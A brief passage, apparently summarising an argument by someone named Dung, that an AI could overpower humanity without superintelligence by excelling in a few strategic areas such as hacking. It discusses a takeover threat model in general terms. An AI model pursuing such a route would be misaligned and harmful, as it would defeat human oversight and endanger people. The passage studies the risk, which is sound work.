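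Dung thinks it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, by being better than people in a few strategically important areas. An AI that was excellent at hacking but poor at writing research reports would be much more worrying than one with the opposite strengths.
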